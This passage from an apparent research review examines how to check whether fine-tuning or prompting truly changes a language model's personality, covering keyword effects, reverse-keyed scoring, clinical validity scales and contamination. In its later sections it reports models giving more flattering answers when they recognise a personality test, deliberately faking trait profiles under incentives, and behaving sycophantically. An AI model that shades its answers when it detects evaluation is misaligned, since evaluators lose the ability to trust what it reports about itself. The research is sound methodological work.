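Different questionnaires can also overlap. Cho and colleagues trained their FATE-5 system on the BFI and the IPIP-NEO-120 and tested it on the BFI-2 and the Ten-Item Personality Inventory (TIPI). The requested and measured trait levels correlated at .97 to .99. But the BFI-2 is a revision of the BFI and keeps some of its statements word for word, including "is outgoing, sociable" and "tends to be disorganized". The TIPI uses pairs of adjectives such as "reserved, quiet", both of which appear in BFI items. The test is therefore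 not fully independent of the training, though memorised answers alone could hardly explain such high correlations on both questionnaires.

### Rewriting items without the trait words

Rajput and colleagues argue that questionnaires measure personality "beyond keyword matching". They note that simple word-counting classifiers can identify a single trait in a person's writing with 60–80% accuracy, whereas a questionnaire requires consistent answers to many items. But the items themselves are full of trait words, as in "Has a forgiving nature", which practically names agreeableness.

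Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, tested how much these words matter. They rewrote all 44 items of the BFI-44 and all 40 items of a questionnaire about values, aiming to keep what each item measured while making it less obvious. The 16 reverse-keyed BFI items stayed reverse-keyed. For example, "is reserved" became "lets others do most of the talking at gatherings", and "tends to be lazy" became "leaves the laundry until there is nothing left to wear".

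The researchers then gave both versions to eight open-weight models from the Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS families, with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters. The models had received no trait fine-tuning.

Rewriting the items made it harder, but far from impossible, to tell which trait they measured. When the models classified BFI items by trait, their average F1 score (an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1) fell from .85 for the original items to .68 for the rewritten ones. A separate program that compares the meanings of texts matched 77% of the original items and 48% of the rewritten ones to the right trait, compared with about 20% expected from guessing.

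Song and colleagues measured consistency by calculating how much of the variation between a model's item scores depended on which trait the item measured. This share is high if a model answers all the extraversion items alike after recoding, and differently from the neuroticism items. On the BFI, it fell from 49% with the original items to 24% with the rewritten ones, and it fell in all eight models. Random answers would give about 9%. Seven models were significantly above chance on the original items, but only four were on the rewritten ones.

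The size of the drop varied widely between models. Qwen3-30B fell from 62% to 12%, which is close to chance, while Qwen3-235B barely changed (32% to 29%). On the values questionnaire, the average drop was smaller, from 53% to 43%, and not statistically significant.

Easily recognised words therefore seem to account for a good part of the consistency in these models' BFI answers. This does not quite support the argument that keywords cause contradictions, because here the original wording made answers more consistent. A model that simply agreed with every item containing a trait word would have done badly on this measure, because recoding would have turned its agreement with "is reserved" into a low extraversion score. The models apparently used trait words to identify which end of the trait an item described, so a model can depend heavily on these words without agreeing with both sides.

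Some of the drop may occur because the rewritten items are more specific, not because they lack keywords. A specific behavior can be a poor sign of a general trait. "Remains calm in tense situations" became "was the one giving directions when the fire alarm went off", which many calm people could not truthfully claim. People would probably answer the rewritten items less consistently too, so human answers to both versions would help separate the two effects. The consistency measure also combines forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, so it can't show whether consistency fell more for one kind.

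Song and colleagues also compared four models before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. On average, the consistency measure rose from 42% to 61% on the original values questionnaire but stayed at about 45% on the rewritten version. The training apparently made answers more consistent only where the wording made the value easy to recognise. With just four models this is suggestive at best, and the BFI showed no such pattern.

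The same design would suit trait fine-tuning well. Researchers could test a model before and after training with both the original and the rewritten items. If extraversion scores rose only on the original items, the effect of the training would depend on their wording. A similar rise on both versions would be strong evidence against simple keyword matching, unless agreement with items for other traits also rose.

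### How far models depend on trait words

Evidence beyond questionnaires suggests that particular words matter more for some traits than for others. *LEX-EC* (2026) examined how well models judge people's personalities from their writing when some words are masked. In students' self-introductions, masking repeatedly weakened the signal for extraversion, while some other signals remained. Models may rely especially on explicit words for extraversion, so the keyword explanation is perhaps more plausible in the standard example about parties than elsewhere.

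Models can also represent traits in a way that doesn't depend on exact wording. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) identified patterns of activity inside a model that accompany particular traits. Another model then reworded 500 pairs of texts per trait, changing the vocabulary and sentence structure but keeping the meaning. The patterns still responded strongly enough to meet the original thresholds. Fine-tuning could in principle strengthen such a pattern rather than a link to particular words, but this experiment doesn't show which it usually does.

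A looser version of the keyword argument is that the model learns to agree with any statement about sociability, even one that shares no words with the training examples. Unlike strict keyword matching, this would explain agreement with "I keep in the background".

Yanitski and Westbury (2026), in *semanticfa*, used a language model to turn each of the fifty IPIP items into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. The average similarity was .58 between items with opposite keys for the same trait and .57 between items for different traits. If agreement spread from the training examples according to general similarity of meaning, it should spread to introverted statements about as much as to statements about worry or tidiness.

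For agreement to spread to introverted statements but not to other traits, the model would have to identify the topic more precisely than these embeddings do. That is quite possible, since the models that Song and colleagues tested were good at naming the trait behind an ordinary BFI item. Topic matching and yes-saying both predict more agreement with antonym items, so telling them apart requires looking at items for other traits.

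### A model can learn the trait and still answer badly

Talking like an extravert and rating statements about oneself are different tasks, and a model may improve at one without improving at the other. It could become more sociable in conversation and still miss the "not" in "I don't talk a lot", a kind of error that newer models also make in other tasks. Agreement would then rise on both forward-keyed and negated items, as keyword matching also predicts. But agreement would also rise on the paraphrase and fall on "I keep in the background", whereas keyword matching predicts no change on either.

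Cho and colleagues found a large gap between conversation and questionnaires. One of the methods they compared with FATE-5 was PsychAdapter, which trains a small add-on module to push the model's internal state toward a chosen personality. They had pairs of agents with different target personalities talk to each other, and three language models judged which agent showed more of a given trait. With PsychAdapter on Gemma 2 9B, the judges were right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This was the best result of the five methods on that model.

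On the questionnaires, the same combination did worst. Its measured traits missed their targets by an average of about 40 points on a 100-point scale, while always answering in the middle would have missed by about 29. With Llama 3 8B, PsychAdapter's result also depended on the question format. The correlation between requested and measured trait levels was .67 when the questions were conversational and −.10 when the model had to reply with a single digit. A researcher who used only the single-digit format would have concluded that the method had failed, although human raters could also identify the more extreme agent 71% of the time.

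However, these conversations do not prove a deeper change. The language-model judges rated PsychAdapter's dialogues very unnatural, at 15 out of 100 for Llama and 28 for Gemma. An agent that keeps bringing up parties may sound more extraverted than its partner even if its conversation is poor, so keywords could help it in this test too. The module may also have damaged the model's general ability to follow instructions, including a questionnaire's.

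FATE-5 provides better evidence that questionnaire training can teach more than questionnaire answers. Its training includes forward-keyed and reverse-keyed questionnaire items with answers that fit the target personality. When Cho and colleagues removed these items but kept the training on conversations, the judges' accuracy on Llama 3 8B's conversations fell from 75% to 51%, which is no better than guessing. Learning to rate statements correctly in both directions seems to have helped the model express the trait in its own words, which memorising answers would not do.

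Tests in unfamiliar settings can show more about what a model learned. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) fine-tunes models on replies that show a persona in one domain, then measures how often the persona appears in domains the training data did not cover. The rates in different domains often follow a regular relationship across model families, so researchers can partly predict how far a persona will spread. For extraversion, the new domain could be spreadsheet help, where parties and conversations don't naturally come up. A model that contradicted itself on the questionnaire but was reliably more outgoing when helping with spreadsheets would have learned something broader than a response to the questionnaire's keywords.

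## How can reverse-keyed scoring expose a fake trait induction?

A fake trait induction is a change in a model's trait score that comes from response bias, keyword matching or knowledge of the test, without a matching change in disposition. Reverse-keyed items are good at exposing response bias, because a model that has only learned to agree will agree with them too. They can also reveal some keyword matching. The check requires a questionnaire with enough forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, the raw answers, and a copy of the model from before the training.

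### The procedure

1. Give the model the questionnaire before and after training, with the same prompt, answer scale and item order, and save the raw answers.
2. For each trait, average the raw answers to the forward-keyed items (Rf) and to the reverse-keyed items (Rr) separately.
3. Turn the two averages into a trait estimate T and a response bias B, using the formulas of Meyer and colleagues, and calculate how much each changed.
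4. Do the same for traits that the training did not target.
5. Repeat all of this with a control model, trained on the same amount of neutral data in the same format.

The changes can also come straight from the averages:

Change in T = (change in Rf − change in Rr)/2

Change in B = (change in Rf + change in Rr)/2

These add up to the change in Rf, so any rise on the forward-keyed items splits exactly into a trait part and a bias part.

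Subtracting a model's earlier B from its current B also corrects for most of the mismatch in scales whose forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items aren't exact opposites. That mismatch stays roughly constant as long as the items stay the same.

### Three models with the same forward-keyed score

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes three copies of a model to be more extraverted, using a different method for each. The numbers are made up. The last column shows the ordinary trait score on a scale where 30% of the items are reverse-keyed.

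| | Rf | Rr | Trait T | Bias B | Ordinary score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.4 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 0.1 | 3.3 |
| Model X | 4.6 | 1.6 | 4.5 | 0.1 | 4.5 |
| Model Y | 4.6 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 0.7 | 4.2 |
| Model Z | 4.6 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 3.8 |

A scale with only forward-keyed items would rate the three models equal, at 4.6.

Model X now disagrees with introverted statements as strongly as it agrees with extraverted ones. The entire 1.2-point gain is in the trait estimate. A successful induction should produce this pattern, but a model can also produce it without having the trait.

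Model Z's trait estimate is the same as before training, and the half-point rise in its ordinary score comes entirely from response bias. It agrees with "I talk a lot" and nearly as much with "I keep in the background". The trait induction is clearly fake, but the ordinary score alone could make it look like a modest success.

Model Y is harder to interpret. Its answers to introverted statements haven't changed, so the formulas split the gain evenly, with 0.6 points for the trait and 0.6 for the bias. The model may have become somewhat more extraverted and somewhat more inclined to agree. But it may instead have learned only to agree with a certain set of extraverted statements, in which case both "trait" and "bias" are misleading names for the change.

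On a balanced scale, the ordinary score equals T because the bias cancels. Model Z would score 3.3 both before and after training, and the researcher would rightly conclude that it had not become more extraverted. But the score would not show a large side effect of the training, which is that the model now agrees with almost any statement about sociability. Researchers should therefore report B alongside T even when the scale is balanced.

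### What the other traits and the control model add

The extraversion items alone can't show why B rose. The table lists some combinations that would point to different causes, again with made-up numbers.

| Change in B on extraversion | Change in B on untrained traits | Change in B in the control model | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1.2 | +1.2 | 0 | The trait examples taught the model to agree with everything |
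| +1.2 | +1.2 | +1.2 | The answer format, or fine-tuning in general, changed how the model answers |
| +1.2 | 0 | 0 | The model agrees with statements about sociability, whichever way they point |
| +0.6 | 0 | 0 | As in Model Y, the model learned only to accept extraverted statements |

The same comparison applies to the trait estimate. If T for extraversion also rises by 0.4 in the control model, then only 0.8 of Model X's 1.2 points can come from the extraverted content of its training. Training another copy to be introverted would also help. Any bias from the format should affect the extraverted and introverted copies alike, so it largely cancels out when their scores are subtracted.

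Neutral questions have already exposed a response style in a related setting. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) simulated social networks of a hundred agents, each with a Big Five profile in its prompt. The agents discussed gun control and immigration, and Bin Tareaf regularly asked each one in private for its position on a scale from −3 to +3. The agents also gave their position on a neutral statement about pizza toppings.

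With Llama 3.1 8B, the spread of opinion about pizza was unrelated to how extreme the political opinions were (r = −.06). With Qwen2.5-14B, the two rose together (r = .37), so some of the apparent political extremity came from a general tendency to answer emphatically. Bin Tareaf therefore stopped treating extremity as a measure of polarization in that model. The comparison needed only one more question per round, but it isn't perfectly matched because it relates the variance of one answer to the extremity of another. It also detects extreme answering rather than yes-saying.

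### Validity scales in clinical testing

Clinical psychologists have long checked how a person answered before reading any trait score. The best-known example is the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a test of personality and mental illness. Its second edition, the MMPI-2, has 567 true-or-false statements and several validity scales, which measure the quality of the answers instead of a trait. University of Minnesota Press' *Interpretation of MMPI-2 Validity Scales* (2015), a set of training slides, says psychologists read these scales first because they learned what the other scales mean from people who reported their condition accurately.

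The True Response Inconsistency scale (TRIN) detects fixed answering, which means answering "true" or "false" regardless of what the statements mean. It uses 20 pairs of statements with opposite content. Answering "true" to both statements in a pair raises the raw score, and answering "false" to both lowers it. The test converts the raw score to a T-score, on which 50 is average and every 10 points is one standard deviation (this T is unrelated to the trait estimate). The converted score is never below 50 and carries a letter for the direction, so 85T indicates a strong tendency to answer "true" and 85F a strong tendency to answer "false". A score above 80 indicates fixed answering.

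The Variable Response Inconsistency scale (VRIN) detects random answering. It has 47 pairs of statements, some similar in content and some opposite, and it counts inconsistent answers in any direction. A person who answers at random will accept both statements in some opposite pairs and reject both in others. These inconsistencies largely cancel in TRIN but add up in VRIN. According to the slides, a VRIN score above 80 makes the whole profile uninterpretable.

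TRIN measures much the same thing as B, but the before-and-after procedure has no equivalent of VRIN. A model that answers at random averages about 3 on both kinds of item, so it gets a trait estimate of 3 and a bias of 0, just like a consistent respondent in the middle of the scale. B therefore won't show whether training has damaged a model so badly that it picks numbers at random. Researchers can detect this by counting contradictions in matched pairs, or by checking whether answers to items with the same keying have become more scattered.

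Even scales that detect dishonesty depend on keying. The MMPI-2's L scale measures claims of improbable virtue, and all 15 of its items add to the score when answered "false". So do 29 of the 30 items on the K scale, which measures defensiveness. Someone who answers "false" throughout will therefore appear both improbably virtuous and defensive, and University of Minnesota Press recommends using TRIN when interpreting either scale.

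Clinical researchers often exclude people based on these results. For example, *Relationship between subjective cognitive concerns and objective neurocognitive performance* (2025) excluded every patient with an invalid score on revised versions of TRIN or VRIN.

Simulation can show how much fixed answering it takes to change a validity scale's score. In *Psychometric Functioning of The MMPI-A Restructured Form*, Pitta (2016) inserted increasing shares of random, "true" and "false" answers into adolescents' test records. This changed the validity and symptom scores predictably and weakened the link between symptom scores and other information about the adolescents.

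A researcher can do the same with a model's saved answers. The untrained model in the example has a trait estimate of 3.3 and a bias of 0.1. Replacing a random quarter of its answers with 5 raises the bias to about 0.6, and replacing half raises it to about 1.05. The trait estimate moves toward the midpoint, reaching 3.15 when half the answers are replaced. Reaching a forward-keyed average of 4.6 this way would require replacing three quarters of the answers, which would raise the bias to about 1.5. A researcher can use these values to translate an observed B into the share of answers that would have to be replaced with 5 to produce it.

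### A model that said "true" 96% of the time

In *MindShift*, Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues (2025) gave an adapted MMPI-2 to a range of open-weight models. The models answered as 100 short personas. The researchers presented each statement separately and allowed only "true" or "false" as answers. They then added sentences to the personas to try to raise or lower scores on particular scales, such as depression or cynicism, and measured how far the scores moved.

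They excluded Falcon-7B Instruct from their reliability analysis because it answered "true" 96% of the time, which triggered TRIN. For the remaining models, they compared VRIN with Cronbach's alpha. Alpha was mostly around .8 for models with VRIN below 80, the human cut-off, and untrustworthy for models above it. Alpha began to fall once VRIN passed 60, so the human cut-off may be too lenient for models.

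Alpha can't validate TRIN in the same way because fixed answers can raise alpha, as *Evaluation of internal reliability in the presence of inconsistent responses* also points out.

Vasiliuk and colleagues nevertheless discussed Falcon-7B Instruct's trait scores. They noted that it scored higher than the version without instruction tuning on scales such as fears and obsessiveness, and suggested that instruction tuning might amplify these traits. The table compares the two versions on some of the scales. A score of 50 is the average for language models, and the last column gives the usual MMPI-2 keying.

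| Scale | Falcon-7B | Falcon-7B Instruct | Answer that raises the score on most items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antisocial practices | 51 | 64 | True |
| Cynicism | 51 | 62 | True |
| Obsessiveness | 48 | 60 | True |
| Fears | 47 | 57 | True |
| Social discomfort | 41 | 47 | About even |
| Health concerns | 61 | 43 | False |
| Defensiveness (K) | 48 | 36 | False |
| Lie (L) | 54 | 38 | False |

Yes-saying explains these results more simply than a change in personality does. Scores rose on scales where most items count when answered "true", fell where most count when answered "false", and changed least where the two are about even. Thirteen of the 15 trait scales rose by 8 to 18 points; the exceptions were social discomfort and health concerns. Read as a personality change, the results would mean that instruction tuning made the model more antisocial, cynical and fearful but much less worried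 about its health, which is a strange combination.

The comparison works like the before-and-after procedure, with instruction tuning in place of trait fine-tuning. It also shows why researchers should exclude a model that fails a validity check from every later analysis of its traits.

### Screening models' reports about their own answers

Cacioli (2026), in *Before You Interpret the Profile*, applied the clinical approach to a different kind of self-report, a model's confidence in its answers. Twenty models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 524 test items. After each answer, the model chose whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet that it was correct.

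Cacioli built six indices modelled on clinical validity scales. One of them, TRIN, is the share of responses that match the model's more common choice, "keep" or "withdraw". It doesn't use opposite pairs, and Cacioli describes it as a proxy for fixed responding. A model that keeps 95% of its answers may have a fixed habit, or it may be right 95% of the time.

The screen's main thresholds use other indices, such as how often a model keeps a wrong answer. DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 80B Think and Gemma 1B failed. Qwen 80B Think, for example, kept 97% of its wrong answers. Two more had scores elevated enough to warrant caution.

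Cacioli then checked whether each model was more likely to keep an answer when it was correct. The correlation between keeping an answer and its being correct averaged .18 among the 16 models that had not failed, which is modest but mostly reliable. It was close to zero in three of the failed models and −.80 in DeepSeek-R1, which tended to withdraw its correct answers.

Personality research has no answer key, since nobody knows how extraverted a model is. The closest substitute is to correlate a model's raw answers with the keying of the items. A coherent extravert gives high numbers to forward-keyed items and low numbers to reverse-keyed ones, so the correlation is strongly positive. For a model that simply agrees with every item, it is about zero. A strong positive correlation shows that the model responds to what the items mean, but not that its answers are true.

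Cacioli also tested the screen on eight artificial respondents that followed known rules, such as keeping every answer or choosing at random. A researcher could easily do the same for personality tests by writing programs that always agree, answer at random, match keywords or answer as a perfect extravert, and then confirming that the check separates them.

Cacioli's screen passed an artificial respondent that kept a random 80% of its answers, even though its choices contained no information about which answers were correct. Cacioli considers this the right result because the screen is meant to catch extreme habits, and uses the correlation between choices and correctness to catch milder ones. Personality screens also need a second check for milder habits, because excluding models that agree with 96% of items would leave in many that agree with 70% regardless of the items' content.

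A model that passes a validity check in one format may fail in another. Twelve of the 20 models had inconsistent validity results between judging an answer they had already given and deciding in advance how to approach a question. A check on a model fine-tuned to show a trait should therefore use the same format as the trait test.

### Checking an induction by rank correlation

Many studies check a trait induction without looking at response bias. They ask for several levels of a trait, measure each version with a questionnaire, and correlate the requested levels with the measured ones. Bin Tareaf's simulations are a careful recent example. Every personality profile was tested on the 120-item IPIP-NEO before the main experiment, and a model was included only if the rank correlation between requested and measured levels was at least .60. Rank correlation compares only the order of the scores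 and equals 1 when the two orders match.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the main model, the correlation averaged .93 across the five traits. Qwen2.5-3B failed the check, with a correlation of only .48 for agreeableness. Without the check, a researcher using that model would have compared "agreeable" and "disagreeable" groups without knowing which group was actually more agreeable.

Results from Llama 3.2 3B revealed a problem with the check. The model put nine profiles in almost perfect order on agreeableness, with a correlation of .96, but the highest and lowest levels differed by only 0.71 points on the five-point scale, compared with 3.06 in Llama 3.1 8B. Groups of agents simulated with the smaller model also behaved almost identically whatever their personalities. Bin Tareaf reports adding a second requirement after seeing this case, that the highest and lowest levels differ by at least one point.

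The order of the scores is a poor guide to their size, partly because these nine profiles used only three levels of each trait. A model that ranks the levels correctly gets a correlation of about .95, barring ties, whether its scores for the levels are far apart or nearly the same. All four models that passed were at or just above that value. The threshold of .60 is also fairly low for nine profiles, since random scores would reach it about one time in twenty.

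Neither requirement separates the trait from response bias. A bias that is the same at every level doesn't change the order, so a model can be strongly biased toward agreement and still pass. This does little harm if the aim is only to create differences between agents. A bias that changes with the requested level is more serious. For instance, a prompt describing an "extremely" extraverted person might make the model agree more with everything.

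This could happen on the IPIP-NEO-120's extraversion scale, where only a quarter of the items are reverse-keyed. Suppose nine prompts leave the trait estimate at 3 but raise the bias in equal steps from −1 to +1. The extraversion score then rises steadily from 2.5 to 3.5. The rank correlation is 1 and the difference is one point, so the model passes both requirements even though its trait estimate did not change.

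The questionnaire's usual key shows that this didn't happen on the two traits Bin Tareaf used to compare models. Half the openness items are reverse-keyed, so response bias cancels out. On agreeableness, 17 of the 24 items are reverse-keyed, and bias alone could separate the highest and lowest levels by at most about 1.7 points. The four models that passed had differences of 1.84 to 3.06, so their trait estimates must have moved. However, that guarantee comes from how this questionnaire is keyed rather than from the check.

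With a small change, the check would work on any questionnaire with both kinds of item. Researchers could compare the requested level with T and B separately, and require T to rise by a useful amount while B stays roughly flat. Even then, the result would concern only the questionnaire. Bin Tareaf calls this kind of validity "necessary but far from sufficient".

### Too few items, and answers near the ceiling

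B is only as good as the smaller half of the scale. Suppose training changes answers by different amounts on different items, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The standard error of the change in T or B, a measure of its typical error, is then

½ × √(1/number of forward-keyed items + 1/number of reverse-keyed items)

This comes to 0.13 points with thirty items of each kind and 0.32 with five of each. With eight of one kind and two of the other, as on the fifty-item IPIP's emotional stability scale, it is 0.40. Model Y's change in bias of 0.6 would be convincing on the longest of these scales, but could easily be due to chance on the emotional stability scale. Running the test thirty times doesn't help much, because every run uses the same two items.

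Many existing instruments have too few items keyed in one direction for this comparison. Meyer and colleagues could compare forward-keyed and reverse-keyed profiles on only 14 of their 29 instruments. One of the 14 had a single reverse-keyed item, so they had to extrapolate its value.

The limits of the answer scale can cause a different error. Suppose a model already averages 4.8 on the forward-keyed items, and training pushes its agreement with every statement up by one point. The forward-keyed average can rise by only 0.2 before reaching 5, while the reverse-keyed average rises by 1. The formulas then give a bias increase of 0.6 and a trait decrease of 0.4, so the model appears less extraverted when it has only become more likely to agree with any statement. If either average is close to 1 or 5 before training, researchers should use items that are harder to accept or reject.

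### Scoring mistakes that reverse the conclusion

The formulas for T and B need raw answers, but many scoring programs recode reverse-keyed items automatically. A researcher who puts the recoded average into the formulas will swap the trait and bias estimates. Model X, the successful induction, would get a trait estimate of 3.1 and a bias of 1.5. Model Z, the yes-sayer, would get a trait estimate of 4.3 and a bias of 0.3. These numbers look plausible, but they would lead the researcher to mistake Model X for the fake induction and Model Z for the successful one.

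If the answer scale runs the other way, so that 1 means "strongly agree", every answer has to be flipped before scoring. Otherwise T moves to the opposite side of the midpoint and B changes sign. Model X would then look like a firm introvert with a trait estimate of 1.5, and Model Z like a naysayer with a bias of −1.3. This is a risk in studies that change the direction of the scale between prompts, as Rajput and colleagues did.

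Keying errors on individual items are harder to notice. Bin Tareaf took the scoring key from the published version and confirmed that the item file had 120 items, 24 per trait and no duplicates. These precautions are sensible, but counting items can't reveal a plus sign that should be a minus. An artificial respondent that answers every item as a perfect extravert would reveal the error only if someone chose its answers by reading the statements, without consulting the key. Publishing the raw answers lets other researchers find such errors.

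### Where to set the threshold

A TRIN score of 80 means that a person's answers are three standard deviations more one-sided than the average among people taking a particular test. That average is of little use for judging how far a language model's bias has to rise before its trait score becomes misleading, and the VRIN results in MindShift suggest that human cut-offs can be wrong for models.

If the reference group is made up of models and most of them lean heavily toward agreement or disagreement, a badly biased model looks normal. A threshold based on that group also shifts whenever the set of models changes, as Cacioli acknowledges about the cut-offs for "elevated" scores.

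For trait fine-tuning, the control models offer a more relevant standard. A researcher could train several on neutral data, each with a different random seed, to see how much B changes by chance. If B rises well beyond that range in a trait fine-tuned model, the rise needs an explanation. How much it matters depends on its size relative to the change in T. For example, a 0.2 increase in B would be a minor flaw if T rose by 1.2, but would cast doubt on the result if T rose by only 0.3.

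### Reversing the labels instead of the statements

Writing good opposites is laborious. Meyer and colleagues propose an easier alternative, which nobody has yet tested: reversing the answer scale on half the items. The statements would stay the same, but 1 would mean "strongly agree" on some of them and "strongly disagree" on others.

The proposal should correct for a preference for high numbers. Let T be the trait level, N the preference for high numbers, and A a preference for agreeing, whatever number "agree" has. With only forward-keyed items, the average raw answer is T + A + N under the normal labels and 6 − T − A + N under the reversed ones. Adding the two isolates N, but subtracting them leaves T and A combined. A model that agrees with every statement would choose the "agree" label wherever it appeared and still score as an extravert. Some models seem to affirm questions regardless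 of the label, as Huang found with GPT-5.6 Luna.

Reversed labels could therefore supplement reverse-keyed items but not replace them. Using both, with reversed labels on half of each kind of item, adds two averages for the reverse-keyed items, 6 − T + A + N under normal labels and T − A + N under reversed labels. The four averages are enough to estimate T, A and N separately. Smaller models may struggle with a scale that changes direction from item to item, so the untrained model should take this version first.

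## Can a model pass the reverse-keyed check without having the trait?

A model can pass the check without having the trait. In the previous section, Model X agreed with extraverted statements, rejected introverted ones and leaned no further toward agreement than before. A model that had become more sociable would answer this way, but so would one that knew the scoring key, one that recognised the test and worked out what an extravert would say, or one that was playing a part. The check catches models that ignore the meaning of a statement, which none of these models would do.

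### Knowing the answer key

A model fine-tuned on questionnaire items may have memorised the answers to both the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. Testing it on a different questionnaire removes that problem only if the second questionnaire wasn't in the model's original training data, and the popular ones are all online.

Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on the content and scoring of four questionnaires, including the BFI-44 and the Short Dark Triad (SD3). The models were very good at naming the trait or value that an item measures (an average F1 score of .94). In another task, they stated how many points each possible answer earns, including on reverse-keyed items. GPT-5 was off by an average of 0.01 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 0.16, while random guessing on a five-point scale would be off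 by 1.6.

In the most relevant task, the model was given an item and a target score and had to choose the answer that would earn that score. GPT-5 missed its targets by 0.10 points on average. Of the four questionnaires, only the BFI-44 and the SD3 have reverse-keyed items under the usual keys, and a model that ignored the keying would miss by about 0.37 points across all four. GPT-5 must therefore have reversed its answers to most of the reverse-keyed items. The average miss for all 21 models was 0.45 points, so not every model can do this reliably.

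Han and colleagues interpret these abilities as signs that the questionnaires were in the training data. But a model can infer from the ordinary meaning of "is reserved" that it counts against extraversion, without having seen the key. When the researchers blanked out the most important word of an item, Qwen3-235B supplied it only 18% of the time, compared with 79% for GPT-5. Qwen3-235B was also poor at stating the points for each answer, yet it hit its target scores almost as accurately as GPT-5, missing by 0.12 on average. Models apparently don't need to have memorized a questionnaire to produce a chosen score on it.

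In these tasks, the models were told which score to produce. The results show that a model can choose its answers to fit a scoring key, but not whether it does so when a researcher only asks it to describe itself.

### Recognising the test

A model may also change its answers because it detects that it is taking a personality test. Salecha and colleagues found that models shifted toward more flattering answers when they saw several items at once, and reverse-keyed items can't expose this shift. The shift was about as large when the researchers paraphrased the items or shuffled their order, so detection doesn't seem to depend on the exact wording.

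Recognising the questionnaire could matter for trait fine-tuning even if the trait isn't flattering. A model trained on an introvert's conversations might infer that it is supposed to be an introvert, recognise the questionnaire, and answer as introverts usually do. Its answers would then show that it had correctly inferred the character it was given, but not that it behaved like that character anywhere else.

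### Playing a part

*Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (Popa, Cola and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that models can distort their answers in a consistent direction. Popa, Cola and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V3.2, on the three Dark Triad traits. For each trait, the models read about 1,000 descriptions of everyday situations and chose one of four responses to each. Two responses showed a high level of the trait and two a low level, in random order, and the score was the percentage of high-trait choices. A model that always picked the first option would score about 50%, so the design protects against fixed habits much as a balanced scale does for agree-or-disagree items.

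The baseline prompt told the model that its answers were private and that nobody would judge them. Four other prompts implied an incentive but gave no instructions on how to answer. One described an assessment for a job at a psychological treatment center, another described an assessment for a leadership job that involved decisions harmful to employees, and two described court evaluations. Compared with the baseline, most models scored lower on Machiavellianism and narcissism for the treatment center job and higher for the leadership job. Psychopathy scores changed less consistently, partly because several models already scored near zero.

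For the leadership job, the researchers then explicitly told the models to project "a ruthless strategic profile". Most models' scores for Machiavellianism and narcissism rose by more than 70 percentage points, so they ended above 70%. Neither random choices nor a preference for one position could produce scores that high, so these models must have picked out the high-trait responses by their content.

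In the court setting, the explicit instruction led to smaller increases, which Popa and colleagues interpret as sensitivity to context. But the court setting required models to simulate severe psychological impairment, which is quite different from being manipulative, so a skilled actor should also get a lower Machiavellianism score. GPT-4.1's results are harder to interpret because 37% to 61% of its responses were missing or blocked in some explicit conditions.

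In a personality study that uses persona prompts, the model is supposed to play a part. Playing a part becomes a problem when a researcher wants to conclude that training changed the model's own tendencies. To support that conclusion, the change should persist without being prompted and affect more than questionnaire answers.

### Does behavior follow the self-description?

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether persona prompts change behavior as well as questionnaire answers. They gave 12 models a list of trait words describing a persona that was either agreeable or high in self-regulation (self-control in pursuit of goals). The models then filled in questionnaires and did a related task.

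The agreeableness task measured sycophancy. The model answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user's opposing opinion and could change its answer. The self-regulation task was a card game in which turning over more of the 32 cards raised both the reward and the risk of a penalty.

The researchers tested how well each measure predicted whether a model had received the persona, using a regression coefficient that is 0 when the measure has no predictive value. Depending on the style of prompt, the coefficients were between 3.6 and 4.4 for self-reported agreeableness and between −0.05 and 0.32 for sycophancy. For the other persona, they were between 2.2 and 2.9 for self-reported self-regulation and between −0.14 and 0.20 for risk-taking. The personas clearly changed what the models wrote about themselves but had little effect on their behavior in the two tasks.

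The comparison somewhat favors the questionnaire, because its agreeableness items use almost the same words as the persona prompt, while the behavioral tasks are much less closely related to it. A kind person, for example, doesn't necessarily abandon a moral opinion when someone disagrees. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* points out that even in people, broad traits rarely correlate above .20 with a specific behavior.

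That later study, by much the same team, made it easier for self-reports to predict behavior. It used questions about the specific behavior, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in the card game, and put them in the same conversation as the task. Across 11 models, the average correlation between stated intentions or attitudes and behavior was .40 on three tasks, similar to the figure for people. The correlation was .67 for honesty (how well a model's confidence matched its accuracy), .47 for sycophancy and .22 for the card game. Big Five scores did not predict behavior on any of the three tasks.

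Part of this agreement came from having the self-reports and the task in the same conversation. The prompts described a policy, such as avoiding losses, and the models tended to adopt a policy after evaluating it. When the task was moved to a separate conversation, the correlation between self-reports and behavior fell from .47 to −.07 for sycophancy, but only to .53 for honesty. Only two models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, still had a clearly positive correlation overall. Self-reports about sycophancy were fairly similar in the two settings (r = .59), but sycophantic behavior was not (r = −.02). Persona prompts made self-reports more stable between conversations in 75% of cases, but did not restore the correlation with behavior in any of the nine models that had lost it.

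In a fourth task, on implicit bias, models gave more stereotyped answers when they reported a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes (r = −.59), and this also held in separate conversations. A self-report can therefore predict behavior, but in the opposite direction from what one would expect.

*From Representations to Behaviors* reports more success in changing behavior, at least when researchers intervene inside the model. It compares three ways of raising or lowering a trait in one 8-billion-parameter model. The first is a persona prompt. The second strengthens or weakens a single internal feature, a pattern of activity associated with the trait. The third adds the average difference between the model's internal states for high-trait and low-trait examples. The model then advised people in realistic situations by choosing between options that reflected different levels of the trait. The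 table shows the percentage of high-trait choices after attempts to raise and to lower the trait.

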